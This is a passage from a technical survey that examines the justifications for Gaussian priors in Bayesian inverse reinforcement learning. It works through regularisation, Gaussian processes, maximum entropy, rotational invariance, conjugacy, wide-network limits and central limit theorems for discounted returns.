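Choi and Kim say that a Gaussian or Laplacian prior is suitable "if we prefer rewards to be close to some specific values". This is a preference about the inferred rewards more than a belief about the true ones. Using the prior this way amounts to regularisation, which means adding a penalty to an objective to discourage extreme solutions.

For a MAP estimate, a penalty and a prior are mathematically the same thing. If the reward weights w have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance σ², then

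log posterior = log-likelihood − (the sum of w² over all weights) / (2σ²) + a constant

A researcher who subtracts λ times the sum of squared weights from the log-likelihood is therefore using a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2λ).

Choi and Kim fit five earlier algorithms into their framework. Only maximum margin planning has a Gaussian prior. It looks for a reward under which the expert outperforms other policies by a wide margin. The other four, including maximum entropy IRL, have uniform priors. Ramachandran and Amir had already shown that the original IRL algorithm, by Ng and Russell, corresponds to a Laplacian prior when the expert is optimal and the full policy is known. Choi and Kim assign a uniform prior to a later version of that algorithm, which learns from sampled trajectories. These early algorithms are therefore poor evidence that the Gaussian prior was standard from the start.

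The Gaussian prior is still not universal. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes a uniform prior over a box of reward functions as the common choice, and criticises it for giving some policies more weight than others.

Regularisation explains why a method has a penalty, but not why the penalty is squared. Choi and Kim's gridworld experiments can't settle whether it should be squared, because Choi and Kim drew the true weights from a Gaussian and gave their algorithm the same Gaussian as its prior. Their good results with it show only that a correct prior helps.

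### Smoothness across similar states

Levine and colleagues have a different aim. They want to learn rewards that are nonlinear functions of a state's features, and to find out which features matter. They also want the result to carry over to states that the expert never visited. A Gaussian process can do all of this. For two states with feature vectors x and x′, their kernel (the covariance between the two rewards) is

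k(x, x′) = v exp(−½ Σ λᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here v is the overall variance and λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If λᵢ is close to zero, two states can differ greatly in that feature and still have similar rewards.

The algorithm has to invert a covariance matrix at every step, and the cost of that grows with the cube of the number of points. Levine and colleagues therefore don't learn a separate reward for every state in a large problem. They choose a smaller set of inducing points, made up of the states in the demonstrations and some random additional ones, and learn a list of rewards u for those. The remaining rewards come from the formula

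r = K_ru K_uu⁻¹ u

where K_uu contains the kernel values between pairs of inducing points, and K_ru those between each state and each inducing point. The formula gives the mean of r when u is known. There is still some uncertainty around that mean, but the algorithm ignores it to avoid an integral that has no closed form.

Suppose there is one feature, v and λ are both 1, and the only inducing point is at x = 0 with a reward of 1. A state at x = 1 gets a reward of 0.61, and a state at x = 3 gets 0.01, close to the prior mean of zero. With λ at 0.1, the feature matters less, and the two rewards are 0.95 and 0.64.

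To choose u and the kernel's parameters, the algorithm maximises the sum of two terms. One is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model, which uses the soft Q-values described above. The other is the log density of the Gaussian process:

−½ uᵀ K_uu⁻¹ u − ½ ln |K_uu| + a constant + the log prior on the kernel's parameters

The first part of this expression penalises rewards that differ between similar states. Suppose two inducing points have a correlation of 0.61, as states one unit apart do in the example. The penalty is 0.62 if both have a reward of 1, and 2.54 if one has a reward of 1 and the other −1. If the rewards were independent, the penalty would be 1 in both cases. The second part, which contains the determinant of K_uu, penalises kernels that are too flexible.

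Learning the kernel makes the problem non-convex, so Levine and colleagues restart the optimisation from several random points. The determinant term also lets the score grow without limit if the variance and all the rewards shrink towards zero together, so they add a penalty on the kernel's parameters.

The Gaussian prior gives the method simple formulas for filling in missing rewards and scoring kernels, but the smoothness comes from the kernel. A Student's t process with the same kernel has heavier tails, yet it fills in missing rewards with the same formula. The reasons Levine and colleagues give are therefore good reasons for correlating rewards across states, but they do little to justify choosing a Gaussian distribution.

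Their experiments don't test the prior's shape either. In one, an agent moves around a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects on it. The true reward is positive near certain combinations of colours, negative near others and zero elsewhere, so its values are distributed nothing like a bell curve. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned rewards consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward. The method also did better than a version of maximum entropy IRL with a Laplacian prior, but that version could learn only linear rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior's shape.

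Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, adopt the zero-mean Gaussian process from Levine and colleagues because they too want a flexible, nonlinear reward. They explicitly assume that states with similar features have similar rewards. How well this assumption holds depends on the features, so they add a second layer of Gaussian processes that learns better ones. With the kernel they use, the prior on any single state's reward is still Gaussian, but the joint prior on several states' rewards is not, because the correlations between them depend on the learned features, which are uncertain.

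### Simplicity, or no reason at all

Chan and van der Schaar use a Gaussian-process prior "for simplicity". They say that they are agnostic about the form of the prior and that other distributions could easily replace it.

The simplification is in the training objective, which includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the approximate posterior has moved from the prior. For a single reward with a N(0, 1) prior and a Gaussian approximate posterior with mean m and standard deviation s, this is

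½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

so the algorithm can calculate it exactly without drawing samples. The m² is the same squared penalty as in regularisation. In the final objective, Chan and van der Schaar apply the divergence to one state and action at a time. Correlations between states then have no effect, and their Gaussian process works like a set of independent N(0, 1) priors. The smoothness argument for Gaussian processes therefore doesn't apply to their method, even though the name of the prior is the same.

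Bajgar and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the divergence has an exact formula when the prior is Gaussian and the number of states is finite. But convenience can't explain the Gaussian prior in Bajgar and colleagues' 2024 algorithm, which draws samples from the posterior and would work with almost any smooth prior density. In their gridworld they use independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and give no reason. One square has a true reward of −30, and their prior gives a reward of −30 or lower a probability of about 1 in 740.

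In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) model each agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus a weighted average of everyone else's, where the weight represents altruism. They use independent Gaussian priors on the rewards, and give a reason for centring them at zero but not for making them Gaussian. Their model also assumes that intrinsic rewards stay between a fixed minimum and maximum, which a Gaussian doesn't guarantee.

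*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) handles demonstrations from experts who may want different things. It groups the demonstrations using a Dirichlet process, a prior that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Each new group gets its reward weights from independent N(0, 1) distributions, a choice the model's definition doesn't explain. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* also presents the Gaussian process as simply part of Bayesian IRL.

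One reason comes from zero-shot reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field that also needs a distribution over possible rewards, because it prepares an agent for tasks before anyone has specified the reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) calls its independent Gaussian prior "very agnostic", because the reward of each state is independent of all the others. Like Ramachandran and Amir's appeal to maximum entropy, this is an argument about independence. The prior isn't agnostic about scale, since the variance of a state's reward is one over the state's share of the data. A state that accounts for 1% of the data gets a standard deviation of 10. The paper also considers a Gaussian prior that favours similar rewards in related states, so a prior can be Gaussian without being agnostic in the paper's sense.

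### How often each reason occurs

The table covers the twelve IRL works but not the zero-shot paper. Qiao and Beling's 2011 and 2012 versions count as one work. Qiao and Beling appear twice, as do Lin and colleagues, because each group gives two kinds of reason.

| Reason | Works | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability or simplicity | 4 | Qiao and Beling; Lin and colleagues; Chan and van der Schaar; Bajgar and colleagues, 2026 |
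| Belief about the rewards | 3 | Ramachandran and Amir; Qiao and Beling; Lin and colleagues |
| Smoothness or flexibility | 2 | Levine and colleagues; Jin and colleagues |
| Regularisation | 1 | Choi and Kim |
| None given for the shape | 4 | Bajgar and colleagues, 2024; Villin and Dimitrakakis; *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*; *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* |

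Some of these classifications are debatable. Bajgar and colleagues (2026), for example, mention the exact formula as a useful fact but don't explicitly give it as the reason for their prior. The twelve works also fall far short of covering all of Bayesian IRL, and they aren't independent. Beling is an author of two of them, Bajgar and Abate wrote another two with colleagues, and Jin and colleagues took their prior directly from Levine and colleagues.

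## Does any general principle single out the Gaussian?

None of those twelve works derives the Gaussian form from a general principle, though several principles could lead to it. The best known is maximum entropy.

### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a distribution with density p is −∫ p(r) ln p(r) dr, which measures how spread out the distribution is. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the available information, to assume as little else as possible.

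For someone who knows a reward's mean and variance and nothing more, the answer is the Gaussian, and the proof is short. Let g be the Gaussian with that mean and variance, and p any other density that shares them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from g is never negative, which means that

−∫ p ln p ≤ −∫ p ln g

The left side is the entropy of p. On the right, ln g is a constant minus a multiple of (r − μ)², so its average depends only on the mean and variance. The right side therefore equals the entropy of g. At a variance of 1, the entropy is 1.42 for the Gaussian, 1.35 for the Laplacian and 1.24 for the uniform distribution.

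The maximum entropy principle also favours independence. The joint entropy of several quantities is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals it only when they are independent. Two Gaussian rewards with a correlation of 0.5 have 0.14 nats less entropy than two independent ones with the same variances. This supports Ramachandran and Amir's use of the principle, provided that the researcher has no information about how rewards are related.

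The bell shape comes from fixing the variance. If the researcher instead fixes the averages of some functions f₁, f₂, …, the maximum-entropy density, if it exists, is proportional to exp(λ₁f₁(r) + λ₂f₂(r) + …), with the λs chosen to match those averages.

| What the researcher knows | Maximum-entropy prior |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Gaussian |
| Mean absolute distance from a known centre | Laplacian |
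| Lower and upper bounds | Uniform |
| The reward is positive and has a known mean | Exponential |
| The average of ln(1 + r²) is 2 ln 2 | Cauchy |

If a Gaussian and a Laplacian both have a mean absolute value of 1, the Laplacian has the higher entropy, 1.69 against 1.64. Any distribution has the maximum entropy if the constraint fixes the average of its own log density. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 with a mean of 0 and a variance above 1/3, the maximum-entropy density is lowest at 0 and highest at the two ends. This case is relevant to IRL because many papers, including those of Ramachandran and Amir and of Choi and Kim, assume that rewards are bounded.

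So the argument applies only to someone who knows a reward's variance and little else. In *The central, Gaussian or normal distribution*, Jaynes, the physicist who proposed the principle, describes a case where this is realistic. The mean square of the thermal noise in a circuit follows from the circuit's temperature by a physical law, and experimenters seldom know anything else about the noise. There is no such law for rewards, and a reward doesn't even have a definite variance until someone fixes β.

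When the noise level is unknown, Jaynes recommends keeping the Gaussian form and treating the variance as one more unknown. Doing the same for rewards gives a prior with heavier tails than a Gaussian, because it averages over the possible variances. It also makes the rewards dependent, since one large reward makes a large variance more likely, and therefore other large rewards.

A researcher could estimate the variance from earlier tasks. The maximum entropy principle needs constraints on probabilities, but in practice people have data, so they usually set an expected value equal to a sample average. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996) examines this step. With few data, the sample average may be far from the expected value. If five Gaussian rewards have a sample variance of 1, a 95% confidence interval for the true variance runs from about 0.4 to 8. The new task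 also has to resemble the earlier ones for the estimate to apply.

Jaynes also argues that Gaussian noise models succeed even when the noise isn't Gaussian, because errors tend to cancel. If someone estimates a length by averaging measurements, the estimate's error is the average of the positive and negative errors in the measurements, whatever their distribution. This is a good defence of Gaussian noise models, but it doesn't apply to a prior on rewards, because each state has only one reward and so there are no repeated draws from the prior to average.

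*Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) applies the maximum-entropy principle only to "testable" information, meaning that a definite procedure can check whether a proposed prior agrees with it. Ramachandran and Amir's belief that most states have negligible rewards isn't testable until "most" and "negligible" are given numbers. Suppose it means that 95% of rewards are within 0.1 of zero and all are within 1. The maximum-entropy prior is then flat between −0.1 and 0.1 and flat at a much lower level from there out to ±1, which is neither Gaussian nor Laplacian.

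Jaynes also acknowledged that for continuous quantities the result depends on how one describes the problem. Let c be the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Fixing the mean and variance of c gives a Gaussian, cut off at zero if c must be positive. But someone who asks how many times worse a collision is than running a stop sign may find it more natural to fix the mean and variance of ln c. That gives c a skewed lognormal distribution with a heavy upper tail.

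*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al.) uses the maximum entropy principle to obtain a distribution over sequences of decisions, not over rewards.

### Invariance and the Herschel–Maxwell theorem

To keep the prior from depending on how a problem is described, Jaynes looked for changes that turn the problem into an equivalent one. If a researcher has the same information about both versions, both should have the same prior.

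Adding the same amount to every state's reward leaves behaviour unchanged in a discounted problem that never ends. A prior that is unchanged by such shifts has a constant density along them, so it can't be Gaussian. Ramachandran and Amir offer a prior of this kind, with a density of 1 for every reward function, for people who don't want to set bounds on rewards. Its total probability is infinite, and so is the posterior's, because behaviour gives no information about the overall level of rewards.

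A very wide Gaussian avoids the infinity but doesn't solve the problem, because the prior alone then determines the level. In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) argue that this is true of statistics in general. When a prior with infinite total probability produces a badly behaved posterior, the problem itself may be hard, and a wide but proper prior is likely to cause similar trouble. They also warn against trusting any default prior when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. IRL with a separate reward for every state usually has a sample that small.

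Another invariance does lead to the Gaussian. The Herschel–Maxwell theorem concerns a list of quantities, such as the reward weights w₁ and w₂ of two features, and has two premises:

- The weights are independent.
- Their joint density is unchanged by rotation, so it depends only on the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + w₂²).

It follows that both weights are Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance. The astronomer John Herschel used this argument in 1850 for errors in measuring a star's position, and James Clerk Maxwell applied it ten years later to the velocities of gas molecules.

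Jaynes gives the derivation. Independence makes the joint density a product, f(w₁)f(w₂), and rotation makes it a function g of the length alone:

f(w₁) f(w₂) = g(√(w₁² + w₂²))

Setting w₂ = 0 shows that g(w) = f(w)f(0). Substituting this back and taking logarithms gives

ln[f(w₁)/f(0)] + ln[f(w₂)/f(0)] = ln[f(√(w₁² + w₂²))/f(0)]

A function of w₁ plus the same function of w₂ therefore depends only on w₁² + w₂². This is possible only if the function is a multiple of the square, so f(w) is proportional to exp(−αw²). The constant α has to be positive but is otherwise free. (Bernstein proved a version in which a single rotation, by 45 degrees, is enough.)

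The answer depends on whether it makes sense to rotate the features. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces speed and distance from the kerb with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and few people would call the two descriptions equally natural. Rotational symmetry also depends on the units. Switching from metres per second to kilometres per hour multiplies the speed feature by 3.6 and divides its weight by 3.6, so a prior that is unchanged by rotation in one set of units isn't in the other. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the units, but the prior then depends on which states the researcher used to compute the standard deviations.

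When every state has its own reward, rotational invariance is a strong assumption. In a world of 100 states, it gives a reward of 10 in one state and 0 elsewhere the same density as a reward of 1 in every state, since both vectors have length 10. Someone who expects a few goals and many neutral states should reject this. The density of a Laplacian prior depends on direction as well as length. With two weights of variance 1, a weight vector of length 3 has almost six times the density if it lies along one feature instead of halfway between the two.

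Rotational symmetry is a more plausible assumption when the axes are arbitrary, as with east–west and north–south distances in an open field. The axes are also arbitrary when an algorithm learns its own features by factorising a table of rewards, as Shehab and colleagues' low-rank approach allows. The same table can be split into features and weights in many ways, and the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes.

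Even then, the theorem assumes independence, so it can't justify it. Without independence, rotational symmetry allows many other priors, including a joint Student's t. A result usually credited to the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg narrows them down. If the symmetry has to hold however many features one adds, the weights must be independent zero-mean Gaussians with a common variance that may itself be random. This is a good reply for learned features, but the variance is again unknown, which gives the weights heavier tails and makes them dependent.

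Another formal rule for choosing a prior, besides invariance, excludes the Gaussian. Kass and Wasserman recount how the statistician Harold Jeffreys chose a prior for testing whether the mean of normally distributed measurements is zero. He wanted measurements that agreed perfectly on a nonzero value to be decisive against zero. This requires a prior without finite moments, and the simplest is the Cauchy, whose tails are far heavier than a Gaussian's.

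### Closure and conjugacy

Gaussians are unusually easy to compute with. If a list of rewards r is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then Ar + b is Gaussian with mean Aμ + b and covariance AΣAᵀ. The values of states under a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards, so they are Gaussian too.

Conditioning a Gaussian also gives a Gaussian. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Given r₁ = 2, r₂ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.75. Levine and colleagues' formula for filling in the rewards of unvisited states is the same rule with more states.

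If an algorithm with a Gaussian prior could observe rewards directly, with Gaussian noise, its posterior would also be Gaussian. For example, a N(0, 1) prior and a measurement of 2 with a noise variance of 1 give a N(1, 0.5) posterior. Statisticians call a prior conjugate to a likelihood when the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior.

But an IRL algorithm observes actions, and a Gaussian prior isn't conjugate to the Boltzmann likelihood even in the simplest case. In the two-action example, where A is chosen eight times out of ten, the log-likelihood contains the term −10 ln(1 + exp(d)), which isn't quadratic, so the posterior isn't Gaussian. It peaks at 1.08 but has a mean of 1.16, whereas a Gaussian's peak and mean coincide. Problems with many steps are worse because optimal Q-values aren't linear in the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir remark that deriving the posterior mean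 is hard even under a uniform prior, which is why they draw samples.

If conjugacy were a reason to choose a prior, it would favour a different one here. The conjugate prior for the Boltzmann likelihood has the same form as the likelihood, so it acts like a record of imaginary earlier choices. One imaginary A and one imaginary B give d a density proportional to

exp(d) / (1 + exp(d))²

This is the logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has tails about as heavy as a Laplacian's. Updating it only requires adding counts. The prior counts as one extra A and one extra B, so eight As in ten become nine in twelve, and the posterior peaks at ln 3, or 1.10, almost the same as with the Gaussian prior. This method works directly on Q-values, but it is harder to use when the prior is on the rewards of many connected states.

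Closure under linear maps and conditioning doesn't single out the Gaussian either, because a joint Student's t has the same property, although conditioning changes how heavy its tails are. The Gaussian is still the easiest to use, and Qiao and Beling's quadratic programme benefits from that, but ease of computation isn't evidence that rewards are Gaussian.

### The squared penalty

The equivalence between a Gaussian prior and a squared penalty in MAP estimation doesn't favour the Gaussian over other priors, even though squared penalties are familiar and often work well. Any penalty corresponds to a prior in the same way, as long as the exponential of minus the penalty has a finite integral. For example, the absolute-value penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior.

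A penalty can work well even if the matching prior is not a sensible belief. Suppose the expert in the two-action example picks A six times in ten. With independent Laplacian priors of variance 1, the MAP difference is exactly zero, while the Gaussian gives 0.34. A researcher may welcome the zero because it simplifies the reward function. Yet the Laplacian prior, like the Gaussian, assigns probability zero to an exact tie. The ties come from taking the peak of the posterior.

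The equivalence also holds only for the peak of the posterior, the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim show how much this can matter, using a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, and the expert always takes the first action. Choi and Kim treat the two end rewards as unknown, restrict them to between 0 and 1, and give them Gaussian priors centred on their true values. With the same prior and data, the MAP estimate leads to the expert's policy, but the posterior mean leads to the wrong action in the leftmost state.

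A researcher could defend the squared penalty by its results, for instance by how well it predicts choices the algorithm hasn't seen. Good predictions would support the penalty, and the same test could help set its strength. But this evidence would support only a point estimate, not the probabilities that a full posterior provides.

### Very wide neural networks

When the reward is the output of a neural network, a Gaussian prior can arise without anyone choosing it. Take a network with one hidden layer of H units, whose output for a state x is

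r(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_H h_H(x)

where hⱼ(x) is the output of unit j. Draw all the weights independently, with the same distribution for every unit, and give each vⱼ a mean of zero and a variance of σ²/H. For a fixed state, the reward is a sum of H independent terms, each of them small when H is large. By the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as H grows, and the same holds jointly for the rewards of several states. The limit is therefore a Gaussian process, with covariance

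k(x, x′) = σ² × (the expected value of h(x)h(x′))

Radford Neal proved this in the 1990s, and in 2018 Lee and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues extended it to networks with many layers. (The same theorem might seem to make Q-values Gaussian because they add up many rewards, but that needs a separate argument.)

The individual weights don't have to be Gaussian. Independent Laplacian weights also lead to a Gaussian process, so the finding in *Priors Matter* that a Laplace distribution fits trained weights better doesn't by itself rule out Gaussian outputs. But the weights must have finite variance. With Cauchy output weights, the limit has heavy tails.

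Real networks have finite width, but we can calculate how far they are from the Gaussian limit. Excess kurtosis measures the weight of the tails, and is 0 for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplacian. For a network with Gaussian weights and one hidden layer of H ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the excess kurtosis of the reward is 15/H. With 100 units it is 0.15, which is hard to notice, but with five units it is 3, the same as a Laplacian's. Adding layers increases the departure from a Gaussian.

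The rewards of different states aren't independent under this prior. In the same network without bias terms, the rewards of two states with perpendicular feature vectors still have a correlation of 0.32. The architecture determines these correlations in advance, and in the infinite-width limit they no longer depend on the random weights. Uncertain features learned from data, like those in Jin and colleagues' two-layer model, disappear in that limit.

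There is also no particular reason for a person's or an animal's reward function to resemble a random network. The result is more useful for describing what researchers have already assumed. Someone who models the reward with a wide network and puts independent priors of finite variance on its weights is using a prior close to a Gaussian process, whether or not they say so.

### What the principles support

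| Principle | Bell shape | Independence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Yes, if only the mean and variance are known | Yes, if nothing is known about correlations | Has to be known already |
| Herschel–Maxwell | Yes, if features can be rotated freely | Assumed | Left free |
| Closure and conjugacy | Only as a convenience | No | No |
| Squared penalty | No | No | No |
| Wide networks | Approximately, for rewards modelled this way | No, rewards are correlated | Depends on the chosen weight variance |

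Maximum entropy and the Herschel–Maxwell theorem give the best arguments for a Gaussian shape, but their premises rarely hold for rewards, and none of the principles sets the scale. The theorem suits features whose choice of axes is arbitrary, while maximum entropy suits a researcher who has a reliable variance from similar tasks. Only maximum entropy supports assuming independence across states, and only when the researcher has no idea which states resemble each other.

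## Are Q-values Gaussian because they add up many rewards?

A Q-value is an expected sum of rewards, and by the central limit theorem sums of many random quantities tend to be Gaussian. This seems to justify a Gaussian prior on Q-values even if the rewards aren't Gaussian. However, Dearden et al.'s *Bayesian Q-learning* applies the theorem to the return rather than the Q-value.

### The four assumptions of Bayesian Q-learning

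The method keeps track of how unsure an agent is of each Q-value, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. The return from each action in each state, with the best policy afterwards, has a normal distribution.
2. The agent's prior beliefs about the mean and precision of one return are independent of its beliefs about any other.
3. Each of these priors is normal-gamma.
4. The beliefs remain independent as the agent learns.

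The central limit theorem supports only the assumption that returns are normally distributed. Dearden and colleagues expect the return to be roughly normal if the discount factor γ is close to 1 and the process is ergodic under the best policy. Ergodic means roughly that the process keeps revisiting the same states and that where it started eventually stops affecting which state it is in.

Dearden and colleagues call the independent priors "fairly innocuous" because they restrict only the agent's initial beliefs. But the Bellman equation connects Q-values even before the agent has seen anything. If an action always leads to the same next state, learning that state's value also gives information about the action's Q-value. They concede that independence after learning is "likely to be violated" for this reason, but assume it anyway so that the agent has to store only four numbers for each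 action in each state.

The normal-gamma assumption gives the Q-value a Student's t prior. The normal-gamma distribution has four parameters, μ₀, λ, α and β. The precision τ has a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β, and given τ, the mean return is normal with mean μ₀ and variance 1/(λτ). The t distribution has 2α degrees of freedom. If α is 2, the Q-value has about a 1 in 210 chance of being more than four standard deviations from its mean, compared with 1 in 16,000 for a Gaussian.

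### Random returns and unknown averages

Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability at every step, and γ is 0.99. The return is nearly normal, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The Q-value is that mean, so anyone who knows the odds knows it is exactly 50.

Now suppose someone knows only that the machine pays out either 50% or 90% of the time. The return is nearly normal in both cases, but this person's prior on the Q-value has two spikes, at 50 and 90. A prior in IRL also describes uncertainty about a fixed expected return, so the central limit theorem for returns can't determine the prior's shape.

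Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, call the noise in returns aleatoric uncertainty and the agent's ignorance, which exploration can reduce, epistemic uncertainty. One version of Dearden and colleagues' algorithm confuses the two. The agent never sees a complete return, only the next reward and state, so it fills in the rest from its current beliefs, and this version treats the result as a real sample of the return. Uncertainty about the next state's Q-value then raises the estimated variance of the return, when it should make the agent less sure of the mean. The agent becomes overconfident and stops exploring too early. Another version averages over the possible values of the missing part. In a maze, it collected about 818 units of reward in the first 20,000 steps, against 403 for the simpler version with the same exploration rule.

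A later method, by Engel and colleagues, does place a Gaussian prior on Q-values, in the form of a Gaussian process. Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that the method models the return as the Q-value plus zero-mean Gaussian noise. The central limit theorem could help justify the Gaussian noise, but the prior needs a separate justification.

### How close to normal is the return?

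*The Discounted Central Limit Theorem and its Berry-Esseen Analogue* (Gerber, 1971) proves that the return, once centred and rescaled, becomes normal as γ approaches 1, if the rewards are independent and identically distributed with a finite third moment. *A quantitative discounted central limit theorem using the Fourier metric* (Katriel, 2018) gives a simple proof that needs only a finite variance.

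At a fixed γ, longer runs don't bring the return any closer to normal, because late rewards are discounted to almost nothing. This may be why *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that discounted sums have no central limit theorem, although it then assumes that returns are approximately normal.

For independent rewards we can calculate how much of their non-normality survives. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and, like excess kurtosis, is 0 for a Gaussian. Both are ratios built from three quantities that add up across independent rewards: the variance, the third central moment, and the fourth cumulant (the fourth central moment minus three times the squared variance). Discounting a reward by γᵗ multiplies these by γ²ᵗ, γ³ᵗ and γ⁴ᵗ. Summing over all steps therefore divides them by 1 − γ², 1 − γ³ and 1 − γ⁴, which gives

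skewness of the return = skewness of one reward × (1 − γ²)^1.5 / (1 − γ³)

excess kurtosis of the return = excess kurtosis of one reward × (1 − γ²) / (1 + γ²)

| Discount factor | Skewness multiplied by | Excess kurtosis multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In an undiscounted sum of n rewards, excess kurtosis shrinks to 1/n of its original value. By this measure, a discounted return is like a sum of about ten rewards at γ = 0.9 and about a hundred at γ = 0.99. Skewness shrinks more slowly, so skewed rewards are the bigger problem.

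In an example from Munos (2019) with a low discount factor, γ = 0.5, each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rewards are then the binary digits of a random number, and the return is uniform between 0 and 2. The formula is consistent with this, since a coin flip has an excess kurtosis of −2, and multiplying that by 0.6 gives −1.2, the value for a uniform distribution. When γ is below 0.5, the distribution has gaps. At γ = 0.4, the return is at least 1 if the first reward is 1 and at most 0.67 if it is 0. Every later reward leaves a similar gap, and the possible returns form a fractal called a Cantor set, as *$L^q$ dimensions of self-similar measures, and applications* (2019) explains.

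Gerber also proved a bound on the error, which Katriel restates. The probability that the return is below any given value differs from the normal one by at most

5.4 × (the average of |R − μ|³) / σ³ × √(1 − γ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a reward R. For coin flips at γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.54, which is useless as a guarantee. The actual error is far smaller, since the return has no skewness and an excess kurtosis of only −0.02.

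### Sparse rewards, endings, dependence and heavy tails

Suppose a reward of 1 arrives with 1% probability at each step, and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the return still has a skewness of 0.93 and an excess kurtosis of 0.95, because on average only one discounted reward contributes to it. At γ = 0.999, these fall to 0.29 and 0.10. As long as rewards keep coming, the return still approaches a Gaussian as γ approaches 1, but sparser rewards require a higher γ for the approximation to be good. *A Central Limit Theorem for Present Values of Discounted Cash Flows* proves a version of this result for payments that arrive at random times, as the discount rate approaches zero.

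If the first reward ends the episode, no discount factor makes the return Gaussian. The return is γ raised to the number of steps taken. With a 1% chance of success at each step and γ = 0.99, it is almost uniform between 0 and 1. Raising γ further pushes all the returns towards 1, and after rescaling they have the skewed shape of the waiting time. More generally, *A central limit theorem for temporally non-homogenous Markov chains* (2015) requires the variance of the total reward to grow without limit, and the influence of past states to keep fading quickly enough.

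When rewards depend on each other, their sum behaves as if it had fewer terms. If the reward is redrawn only every ten steps, a discount factor of 0.99 removes only about as much excess kurtosis as 0.9 does with independent rewards. The return can still approach a normal distribution if the dependence is moderate. For a Markov chain with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, *Rates of Convergence in the Central Limit Theorem for Markov Chains* (2024) shows that the distance from normal after n undiscounted steps shrinks at least as fast as (log n)²/√n, which is nearly the rate for independent rewards. *Approximations for the Distribution of Perpetuities with Small Discount Rates* (Blanchet and Glynn, 2018) extends the discounted theorem to dependent rewards and, in some cases, adds a correction for skewness. But if chance sends the agent early on into one of two regions that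 it can never leave, the return can have two peaks at any discount factor.

*Normality-Guided Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Byun and Perrault, 2022) compares normal curves with the return distributions that algorithms learned in video games and robot simulations. The fits looked close, even in Breakout and Space Invaders, where the theorem's conditions may not hold. Byun and Perrault expect returns to be approximately normal in tasks with randomness and frequent rewards.

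Their measurements suggest that averaging isn't the whole explanation, however. If rewards along a run were close to independent, the standard deviation of the remaining return would fall with the square root of the remaining time. With a fifth of the run left, it would be 45% of its starting value. For a simulated cheetah it was 47%, but for a hopping robot it was 20%, in proportion to the time itself. That pattern would arise if whole runs went well or badly, so that there were few independent rewards to average. (Van der Vaart and colleagues have also objected to the normality assumption and tested it; their results appear below with other measurements.)

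The central limit theorem does not apply when rewards have infinite variance. If rewards have a Cauchy distribution, so does the return, whatever the discount factor. Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel (2022), in *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation*, prove that when the tails of the reward distribution follow a power law, the tails of the return follow the same one. This holds even if the variance is finite, so a return can look normal in the middle and still produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution would. They also point out that rewards are bounded when they are a fixed function of finitely many states and actions, which rules out such tails in many standard problems.

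Bayesian Q-learning can work without normal returns, so its success is poor evidence that returns are normal. In one of Dearden and colleagues' tests, an agent chooses between two loops of states and nothing is random, so the return from the best policy doesn't vary. The best version of Bayesian Q-learning still collected 326 units of reward in the first 1,000 steps, against 264 for the best competing method.

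### Adding up unknown rewards

A different central limit argument does bear on priors. Fix a policy, and let m(s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. If the reward depends only on the state, then

Q(s, a) = the sum of m(s′) × r(s′) over all states s′

The weights m already average out the randomness of the environment, so all the remaining uncertainty is about the rewards. If the researcher's prior treats these as independent, the Q-value is a sum of independent unknowns. Its prior is close to Gaussian when many rewards count and none dominates. (This requires a fixed policy. The best policy depends on the unknown rewards, so its weights do too, which the next section takes up.)

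If all rewards have the same prior, the excess kurtosis of the Q-value is that of one reward multiplied by

(the sum of m⁴) / (the sum of m²)²

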